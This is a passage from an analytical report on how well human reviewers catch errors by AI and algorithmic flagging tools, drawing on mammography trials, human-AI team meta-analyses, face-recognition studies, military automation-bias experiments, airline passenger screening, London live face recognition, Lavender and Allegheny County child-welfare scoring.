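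A second study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), was led by one of the same researchers and found almost no benefit. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, ranging from fact-checking and long documents to graduate-level science and detecting deception. They left one source out of the routing test because the AI, GPT-5-mini, already got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the thresholds and the other 952 to test them. The AI alone scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best routing rules scored 69.3%.

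That gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to four questions, too few to distinguish from chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing between them could have reached only about 78% accuracy. The best rules also used people's confidence in their own answers, which would be available in a working service only after people had done the work.

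The results differ partly because people in the first study were better than the AI on the cases sent to them, beating it by 11 points on the sentences where it had low confidence. In the second study, individual participants answered 28.4% of the low-confidence questions correctly, compared with 37.7% for the AI. Many of those questions were hard for everyone, and the participants were not experts.

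The AI's confidence was also less informative in the second study, where it distinguished right from wrong answers to the deception questions no better than chance. This matters because people and the AI made different mistakes on some of those questions. People were better at noticing manipulation and the AI at noticing technical threats, but the confidence score could not be used to tell which kind of question had come up.

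The two studies had similar results where their tasks overlap. One of the nine sources, FACTS Search, contains questions that people can answer by searching the web, much like the task in the first study. Routing raised accuracy on FACTS Search from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as in the first study before people received any help. FACTS Search accounted for three of the four extra correct answers. With such small numbers, the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that routing works when reviewers can look up something that settles the question.

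An intelligence service should expect routing cases to human reviewers to help more with puzzles, such as whether two records belong to the same person, than with judging whether somebody is lying about his intentions. Before introducing routing, the service can have people and the tool answer the same few hundred cases and count how often only the people are right. If that share is 2%, no routing rule can raise accuracy on those cases by more than two percentage points over the tool alone.

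### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme, tested a change in reviewer placement on real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists in this group look for tumours.

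*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while AI reduced reading work by 44%. Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one.

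Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The press release carried by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, describes this as a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to show that the new arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance would not easily explain. It correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups.

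MASAI supports giving some cases more human attention than others. It doesn't show that software can decide cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial also moved the second reader and introduced the AI's help in finding tumours at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. England began a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

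A service could copy the design by sending most flags to Rosa alone and the highest-scoring ones to both Rosa and Sam, but it should not expect the same results as the Swedish trial. MASAI reported about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, including interval cancers, while the search of a million accounts has 0.1 targets per 1,000. At a similar false-positive rate, a much smaller share of the flagged accounts would be real targets.

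The Swedish researchers could also count their misses, because an untreated tumour usually becomes apparent, whereas the service may never learn of a courier it overlooked. False positives are also easier to resolve in medicine. Further scans or a biopsy can normally settle whether a woman has cancer, but no comparable test can settle whether someone is a broker.

Data are far steadier in medicine than in intelligence work, and tumours don't adapt to the software as smugglers do. During the Scottish study, the hospital postponed changes to its mammography machines because earlier work had shown that such changes might affect the AI. An intelligence service can't prevent similar changes in its data, such as when its targets switch phones.

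## What experiments show about human review and error rates

The breast-screening studies tested specialists on one kind of image. Researchers have also run hundreds of experiments in which people did other work, such as diagnosing illnesses or writing text, with and without an AI's help. Pooling these experiments gives the broadest evidence on whether people and AI perform better together than separately.

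### People, AI and both together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. Most of those experiments predate the leading language models, and many used much simpler software, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built a second analysis, which AI agents update as new experiments appear. Its results, published in October in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), cover 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images. The two analyses have almost no papers in common, but in both, people did better with AI than without it, and people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

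The experiments scored different things, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called an effect size, or g:

```
g = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation
```

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If analysts working alone average 70 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 would mean that analysts with AI average 75.3, which is better than about 70% of the analysts working alone. In a separate example, if an AI alone averaged 80 with the same standard deviation, a g of −0.35 would mean that analysts with AI average 76.5.

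| Comparison | 2024 analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The +0.53 comes from 1,955 comparisons, but the −0.35 comes from only 171, in 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the −0.35 to −0.20, so its direction is more certain than its size. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one service. The AI agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found none wrong.

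A service that tests a tool by comparing analysts with and without it, as most of these experiments did, will probably see an improvement, but that comparison won't show whether the tool alone would have done even better.

The effect of human review on error rates depends largely on whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone. Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. Any answer they agree on is kept. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the person picks the right answer 60% of the time.

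| Person alone | AI alone | Together | Change for the person | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 83% | +13 points | −7 points |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | +3 points | +3 points |
| 90% | 70% | 83% | −7 points | −7 points |

A person who is right 70% of the time gains 13 points from an AI that is right 90% of the time, but would have gained 20 by accepting all its answers. The AI is right in 79% of their disagreements, so the person would have to pick the correct answer in more than 79% of them to beat it. A person who is right 90% of the time loses accuracy by listening to a weaker AI. In the AutoAnalysis experiments, AI also improved people's results by a wide margin when it was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger.

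People and AI also did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That fits the argument for routing, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Checking face-recognition matches

An effect size that puts speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale can't show how many false positives reviewers remove or how many real cases they wrongly reject. Edakoth and colleagues measured both for people checking face-recognition matches. They recruited 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photographs chosen with one of four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. Nine pairs showed two different people whom the algorithm would wrongly match, and three showed the same person twice. Volunteers had no time limit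 and answered on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different people".

Face-recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer. The researchers sorted the false matches into three bands by the strictest threshold each could pass.

| Setting | How often two different people score this high | False matches that reviewers accepted |
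|---|---|---|
| Lower | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Medium | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | About 10% |
| Higher | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |

(The medium figure follows from the published d′ and c.)

Edakoth and colleagues found that reviewers caught 91.5% of false matches at the lower threshold and 79% at the strictest one, a drop of about a seventh. The share of false matches that reviewers accepted more than doubled. The paper's discussion overstates the fall in detection, saying it "dropped by more than half".

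Reviewers can accept a larger share of the false matches in a higher score band and still let fewer through, because higher bands contain fewer false matches. Suppose the software compares 10 million pairs of different people. A threshold that passes 1 in 1,000 of them produces 10,000 false matches: 9,000 in the lower band, 900 in the medium band, 90 in the higher band and 10 that score above all three. At the rates in the study, reviewers would accept about 765 from the lower band, 90 from the medium band and 19 from the higher band, plus some of the last 10, which the study did not cover.

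| Threshold passes | False matches before review | False matches after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | About 880 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | About 115 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | About 25 |

The strictest threshold leaves reviewers with the hardest pairs, and they remove only about 75% of the false matches instead of 91%. But they start with a hundredth as many, so far fewer get through. The exact totals are uncertain. The researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band, which makes reviewers look worse than they would on typical false matches. On the other hand, the photographs were all good and came from only about 2,100 people, and a national database would contain people who look more alike.

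Reviewers also recognised only 67% of the true pairs. The software missed at most 1% of true pairs at any of these thresholds, so reviewers would account for nearly all the misses. If the 10 million comparisons also included 1,000 true pairs, the software would find at least 990 at the strictest threshold, and reviewers would confirm about 660 of them. Review would remove 75 false matches but also lose about 330 true ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false match is more than four times as bad as a miss.

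That figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. The pairs that showed the same person were the ones the software rated least similar, and three-quarters of the pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different".

Reviewers' error rates also varied by algorithm. At the higher setting, the published d′ and c imply that reviewers accepted about 29% of one algorithm's false matches and about 17% of those from each of two others. A buyer could reasonably test reviewers on each product's mistakes before choosing between products of similar accuracy. The study isn't strong evidence about these four algorithms, though, because each contributed only three false matches to each band, and one pair of close lookalikes could explain much of the difference.

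Because the volunteers never saw the algorithm's verdict, the study measures how well people compare difficult faces but not how they would respond to a screen that already displays "match". In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label showing an earlier decision shifted people's ratings, so reviewers who can see the verdict may accept more false matches than these volunteers did.

### Experiments with military tasks

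People can make two opposite errors with a machine's advice, and either can be fatal. Automation bias means following wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct advice. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' standard practice was to rely on the automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of the opposite error, the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overruled it.

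Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as aversion among beginners, over-reliance among people with a little knowledge, and better judgement among the well informed. These rates alone can't support that interpretation, because changing an answer is the right response to good advice. Few participants were also near the top of the AI knowledge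 scale.

A better indication comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. The share of their changes that corrected a mistake, rather than replacing a right answer with a wrong one, rose from about 50% among those with little background in AI to nearly 70% among those with the most.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The results cover the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to answer correctly.

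| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, and the difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The figures for rejecting right advice are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the cadets' percentages come from 516 trials, which is close to the number of easy rounds in which a cadet received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or 524). If the total includes every such round, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having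 rejected correct advice.

The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the civilians 52%, so more of the cadets' supposed rejections were probably cases of agreement. The two groups may therefore not have been equally averse, despite their similar rates of 44% and 45%.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates the evidence. The researchers compared two groups and didn't train anyone. The cadets were also better at the task than the other group and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Training may well have helped, but Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

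The largest experiments on serving personnel come from Israel. *Black Box Warfare*, by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The study used a replica of an AI system that helps officers choose targets. Its abstract, which Bruce Schneier quotes in full in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

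A lower approval rate shows that people treated the AI's recommendations with more caution, but it does not measure how often they were wrong. Whether they were too cautious depends on how many of the rejected strikes would have been justified.

### Why the results differ

A person who accepts a fixed share of recommendations, regardless of their quality, can appear biased towards one tool and averse to another. Suppose an officer accepts 70% in this way and receives 1,000 recommendations from each of two tools.

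| Share of the tool's recommendations that are right | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 | 70 |
| 8% | 24 | 644 |

Most of the officer's errors look like aversion when the tool is accurate, but nearly all of them look like automation bias when the tool is as imprecise as the one in the search of a million accounts. A finding that soldiers "trust AI too little" or "too much" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the AI's advice was.

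The Israeli experiments measured officers' aversion to AI relative to a human source, so their results are compatible with officers checking both very lightly. For example, if officers approved 90% of strikes based on human intelligence and 80% of those based on AI, they would be more sceptical of the AI but would still approve most of what it recommended.

That may partly explain the contrast with reports from Gaza. Fortune (2024) relays claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that they spent only seconds on each person recommended by Lavender, an AI system that rated almost everyone in Gaza on how closely they resembled a militant. The officers said they mostly confirmed that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify these accounts, and the Israeli military said it strikes only military targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the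 claim that reviews took seconds was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If the officers' account is right, they were working through a list that reached 37,000 names, under pressures that a survey can't reproduce.

Another difference is that everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, while analysts who receive a list of flags see the machine's answer first. Answering first made veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with an AI in the study by Fogliato and colleagues. The cadets' 8.3% could therefore be lower than the rate at which the same cadets would confirm wrong flags at work.

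Experience with a tool may have the opposite effect from education about AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Participants in the aircraft experiments saw ten rounds of advice that was right or wrong at random, so, unlike an analyst whose tool has been right for six months, they had no run of good results to make them complacent.

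Differences in the stakes and the available evidence probably explain much of the rest. Misidentifying a drawing of an aircraft has no consequences for a participant, whereas approving a strike that may kill civilians is frightening even in a simulation. The Israeli personnel also stopped preferring human intelligence once they could see more of the information behind a recommendation, which suggests that part of their aversion was a reasonable reluctance to act on a conclusion without seeing what supported it.

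### How close these tasks are to network analysis

The face study is the closest match, because deciding whether two photographs show the same person is a form of entity resolution. An analyst comparing Tom Reed with Tom Reid would usually have other evidence, so the volunteers' error rates may not apply. But they do show how much a designer's estimate of precision depends on the assumed reviewer error rates. The earlier example assumed that Rosa confirmed 90% of real flags and 10% of false ones. At the volunteers' rates for the higher setting, 67% and 21%, she would confirm 60 targets and 210 innocent accounts, and the precision of her list would fall from 45% to 22%.

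| Experiment | Most similar step in an investigation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Entity resolution | One kind of evidence, and untrained reviewers |
| Aircraft identification | Checking an extracted tie against its source | A few visible features and a few seconds to judge them |
| Israeli targeting | Acting on an assessment | A choice about force, which needs a value judgement as well as a factual one |
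| AutoAnalysis | Extracting ties and drafting text | An average over many unrelated tasks |

None of the individual experiments tested a task like attributing a role to a person. An aircraft belongs to one side or the other, and its wings and tail show which, but no such feature identifies Dina as a broker.

All three tasks also used separate cases, so a mistake on one did not affect the next. A reviewer who decides 95% of merges correctly could still create a false broker like the merged Tom, and an experiment that scores each decision separately would not detect it.

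Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft experiments could not measure people's failures to act when a machine gives no alert, because the only participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. In a search of a million accounts, these failures occur when the machine does not flag a target and nobody reviews it.

No published experiment appears to have tested working intelligence analysts' reviews of an AI's proposed merges, ties or roles against known answers. The closest is a set of experiments in *The Devil You Don’t Know* (Hood, 2023), by a researcher at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. The paper describes some participants as "experienced professionals", which could mean analysts or other staff. Participants were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation the AI gave, whichever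 level they chose. Those who received more explanation said they had relied on the AI more, but their decisions showed that they hadn't. An intelligence service may therefore learn little about how its analysts use a tool by asking how much they trust it.

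## What records of working surveillance systems show

Several agencies have published counts of what their software flagged and what staff did next. These counts come from real cases, with consequences that the tests with photographs and aircraft lacked. Their main weakness is that agencies rarely learn whether their reviewers were right, because the inquiry usually ends once a reviewer rejects a flag.

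### Airline passengers in the European Union

Airlines send booking details to a national passenger information unit one or two days before a flight leaves. Software compares the bookings with police databases and with patterns, such as a last-minute ticket bought with cash for a route popular with drug traffickers. Staff then review the matches and pass some on to the police or border guards.

In 2019 the software matched 0.59% of passengers, and staff passed on matches for 0.11% of passengers, according to a European Commission review (2020). Staff therefore dropped 81% of the matches, compared with 84% in 2018.

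*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, from the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the EU Court of Justice said five out of six people flagged were false matches. Staff rejected about the same share, so the figure appears to treat every rejection as correct. If the staff had Rosa's error rates, they would have confirmed 90% of real matches and 10% of false ones. About 640 of the 5,900 matches would then be real, and the 1,100 that staff passed on would include about 570 real matches and 530 false ones. The published percentages are equally consistent with this case and with one in which staff made no mistakes.

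The Commission could have settled the matter by finding out what happened to the 1,100, but it found that the police and other authorities in some countries gave the passenger units little feedback. They cited confidentiality, data protection and open investigations. In one country they argued that they had no legal basis for reporting back on individual cases. The Commission's main report, *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020), therefore relies on examples from national authorities as evidence that the system works. Some are striking, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

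Germany publishes more. Its federal government (Bundesregierung) answers regular questions from the opposition party Die Linke, most recently in *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
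| Cases from police databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases that staff passed on | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Matches passed on that concerned objects, such as documents | 67,059 | 76,204 |
| Times officers met the passenger and confirmed a wanted person | 10,426 | 12,819 |

German staff passed on 41% of cases in 2025, about twice the European share in 2019. Their software may produce better matches, or the staff may accept weaker ones. Germany also groups repeated matches for the same passenger and flight into one case, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

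The last row comes closest to measuring outcomes. If the government counted objects and cases in the same way, about 24,200 of the cases passed on in 2025 concerned people, and officers confirmed a wanted person in 53% of them. In 2024 the share was 45%. The remaining cases include passengers who booked but never flew, and may include others whom officers missed at the airport, so not all of them are false positives. The government has no outcome data for the 76,204 matches on objects.

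The answers also don't give separate figures for the two kinds of search after review. Most database matches concern someone the police already want, and the reviewer has to decide whether the passenger is that person. Patterns are meant to find people nobody has identified yet, which is closer to the NSA's search for couriers. In October 2025 Germany had 83 patterns in use, the oldest since December 2021. They produced under 2% of the year's cases, so the 41% would be about the same whether staff had accepted or rejected all the cases from patterns.

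German reviewers do seem to have time to consider each case. The unit had 100 staff in mid-2026. If all of them did nothing but review, each would have handled about 11 cases per working day, or one every 43 minutes. They also answer thousands of search requests from other agencies, so they have less time than that for each case, but probably more than a few seconds.

### Live face recognition in London

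With live face recognition, software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. When it finds a match, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials in 2018 and 2019. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) followed 42 matches from the alert to the street:

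```
Matches                                42
  Officers judged not credible         16
  Officers tried to stop the person    26
    Lost in the crowd                   4
    Wrong person                       14
    Right person                        8
```

Only 8 of the 42 facial recognition matches (19%) were verifiably correct. Officers stopped 22 people, of whom 36% were correctly identified. The Metropolitan Police preferred to divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

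The results have since improved. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Over the same period the software wrongly flagged ten people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of them. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* adds that officers spoke briefly to the other six. If each arrest followed one correct alert, at least 99% of the alerts were correct.

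The Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces for the calendar year 2025, and none led to an arrest. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports the count, and a motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the year.

Better software and stricter thresholds probably explain most of this, because the officers reviewing the alerts don't seem to have improved. In the early trials, they rejected 16 matches and stopped 14 wrong people. If all 16 rejections were right, they caught 53% of the false matches before a stop. In the year to September 2025, they avoided stopping four of ten wrongly matched people, or 40%. These numbers are tiny, and officers may have failed to reach some of the four, but there is no sign that the check before a stop has become more effective.

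The stop is a second, much better check, because an officer can ask for identification. None of the false alerts in these figures led to an arrest. A stop can still be unpleasant. In February 2024 officers held Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for about 20 minutes outside London Bridge station after a false match. He says they asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them documents with his name. Thompson and one other person brought the court case that the Met won.

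Critics object to several things about how the police count. Twelve errors in three million faces is one in 250,000, but a rate per face doesn't measure how often alerts are correct. For example, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces in London at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Measured per face, as the Met does, that system was twice as accurate as the Met's own. By contrast, police made 173 arrests as 470,000 people passed fixed cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

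A correct alert may also flag someone who is not a suspect. The campaign group Big Brother Watch points out in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Police can put people on a watchlist for other reasons, such as checking whether a sex offender is obeying a court order. A match with such a person counts as a success whether or not the stop achieves anything.

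The Met's software wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of whom were Black. The Met cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the software balanced across ethnic groups at the thresholds the force uses. Ten cases are too few to refute that finding. But even if half of the people passing the cameras had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about one time in 18, so the force ought to keep publishing the breakdown by ethnicity.

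*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) criticises the Met for not disclosing what its deployments cost. The force's announcements also leave out misses, so nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras without an alert.

### Arrests after a false face match

Police more often use face recognition after a crime, to search a database for someone who resembles a person in a photograph or video. Britain's data protection regulator audited five forces and found that they complied with the rules less well in these searches than when using live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The best-documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition happened in the United States.

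A search like this will find lookalikes even if the offender is not in the database. The software ranks them, and an investigator picks one.

| Person and place | What police relied on | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | A match from a shop's security video, then a photo line-up shown to a security contractor who had only watched the video | Where he was at the time of the theft |
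| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | A match, then a line-up shown to the victim of a carjacking | Whether the woman in the video was pregnant, as Woodruff visibly was at eight months |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | A match, then a line-up shown to the victim | His height, about eight inches more than the victim had described, and his phone's location |

In all three cases, a person reviewed the match and a witness then confirmed it. The witness was not an independent check, because the software had searched a huge collection for the face most like the offender's, and even an innocent person chosen that way was bound to look familiar. The check was weaker still in Robert Williams's case, because the witness, a contractor, had seen only the video that produced the match. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on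 a line-up that directly follows one.

In *Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) examined eight known wrongful arrests. They concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the suspects by ordinary means, such as checking alibis, comparing tattoos, or following up fingerprints and DNA. They also obtained detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence.

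These cases can't provide an error rate, because most departments don't publish how many searches they run or how many arrests follow, and an innocent person who pleads guilty may never be counted. The cases do show that a reviewer, a witness and a written warning that a match is only a lead can all fail in the same case.

### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (2024), an article by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about the targeting system used in Gaza. Some said they spent about 20 seconds checking that a target was a man. They put the system's error rate at about 10%, based on a manual check of several hundred names early in the war.

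If those figures are right, 10% of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak, or 3,700 people, had little or no connection to an armed group. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds each would take 206 hours, roughly five weeks' work for one person. Confirming that each target was male would also have removed very few errors. Because nearly all militants are men, the check catches a phone that has passed to a man's wife or sister, but it misses a male police officer or aid worker whose contacts resemble a militant's.

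The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting that disputes the claim that reviews took only seconds, but they give no other figure.

The accounts differ less than they seem to. Commanders may have decided that a high score was enough. If so, an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name was following the rules of engagement. Nobody outside the military can settle this, because the military has not published review times, rejections, or what it later learned about the people it struck. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret, because it depends on whom the checkers counted as a member of Hamas and excludes any members the system failed to flag.

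### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, takes calls from people who suspect a child is being abused or neglected. Since 2016 a program has given each case a score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. A call worker then decides whether to send an investigator. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

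For a time, a fault caused the program to miscalculate some of its inputs, and workers unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores, which gave them something close to a natural experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Workers' decisions had changed when the county introduced the program, so they weren't just ignoring it.

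Workers had other ways to judge a case, which probably made the difference. They had heard the caller's allegation, which was not part of the score, and could look up the family's history themselves. The fault affected the program's calculation but not the records, so a low score for a family with three recent investigations would look odd to someone who had just read the file.

De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the program would have produced without the fault. Even that faultless score is only a prediction of whether the child will end up in foster care, so the study could show that workers caught miscalculations, but not that children were safer as a result. If workers chose not to investigate, the county might never learn that a child was in danger.

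In a later study of the same programme, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues calculated that following the scores alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. These figures don't show whether the workers also made the decisions more accurate.

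### Security alerts

Analysts in companies' security operations centres review alerts about possible break-ins to computer networks. Most alerts are harmless, so the work resembles Rosa's, but with far more flags. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a program that learned from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close. In six months of real use, it cut the number of alerts that analysts saw by 61%, with a miss rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts.

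Suppose a million alerts include 1,000 that an analyst would call malicious. At those rates the program would close 610,000 alerts, including about 14 of those 1,000. Analysts would still have to read the other 390,000, of which about one in 400 would be malicious instead of one in 1,000. They would have far fewer alerts to read, but the work would be almost as monotonous.

The measured miss rate is accurate only if the analysts were right, because the program was both trained on their decisions and judged against them. If analysts habitually close the alerts from a certain kind of attack, the program will learn to close them too, and its measured miss rate will stay at 1.36%. A company can find such an error only through evidence from outside the alert queue, such as a customer discovering stolen data or its own testers staging a break-in to see whether anyone notices.

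People who do this work are aware of the risk. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about using language models. Most valued the models for repetitive jobs such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting and analysing attacks. False positives have long been the main complaint in these centres, but the practitioners now worried more that colleagues would miss attacks by relying too much on a model. Thurner and colleagues collected opinions and did not count missed attacks, so the interviews can't show whether the worry is justified.

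### Information and time

These cases can be read as showing that review removes most errors when reviewers have enough time and have information that the tool did not use. The table shows how well the cases fit that reading.

| Case | Information the tool did not use | Time | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU passengers | Probably other details in the booking and police file | In Germany, at most about 43 minutes a case | Staff dropped about four matches in five, but few outcomes are known |
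| London, before a stop | Little beyond the officer's own eyes | Usually seconds | Officers avoided 16 of 30, later 4 of 10 |
| London, after a stop | Identity documents and answers | Minutes | None of the ten led to an arrest |
| American wrongful arrests | Alibis, height, phone records, mostly unused | Days to months | None removed, because only failures are in the sample |
| Lavender | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown |
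| Allegheny County | The caller's account and the family's file | Enough to consult them | Workers followed wrong scores less often |

The passenger units and Allegheny County appear to fit this pattern, but the American arrests do not. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams 15 months after the theft and could have asked him at any time in between where he had been when it happened. They had time and access to independent evidence but used neither. In London, a few minutes were enough once officers had someone's documents. Reviewers seem to need only enough time to look at new evidence, and the evidence helps only if they look at it.

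The security alerts can't be used to test the idea, because the analysts' own decisions define what counts as an error. The passenger figures have a milder form of the same problem. Agencies may well also be more likely to publish good results than bad ones.

Review may instead have worked because the reviewer could look up the answer, which fits the evidence about equally well. A reviewer can check whether a passenger is the person in the police file, and a London officer can settle the same question with a driving licence. Even in Allegheny County, the workers were catching a mistake about a family's past, and nobody showed that they could predict a child's future better than the program. Whether a man in Gaza belonged to an armed group was often a harder kind of question to answer.

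## Giving reviewers the evidence, time and practice they need

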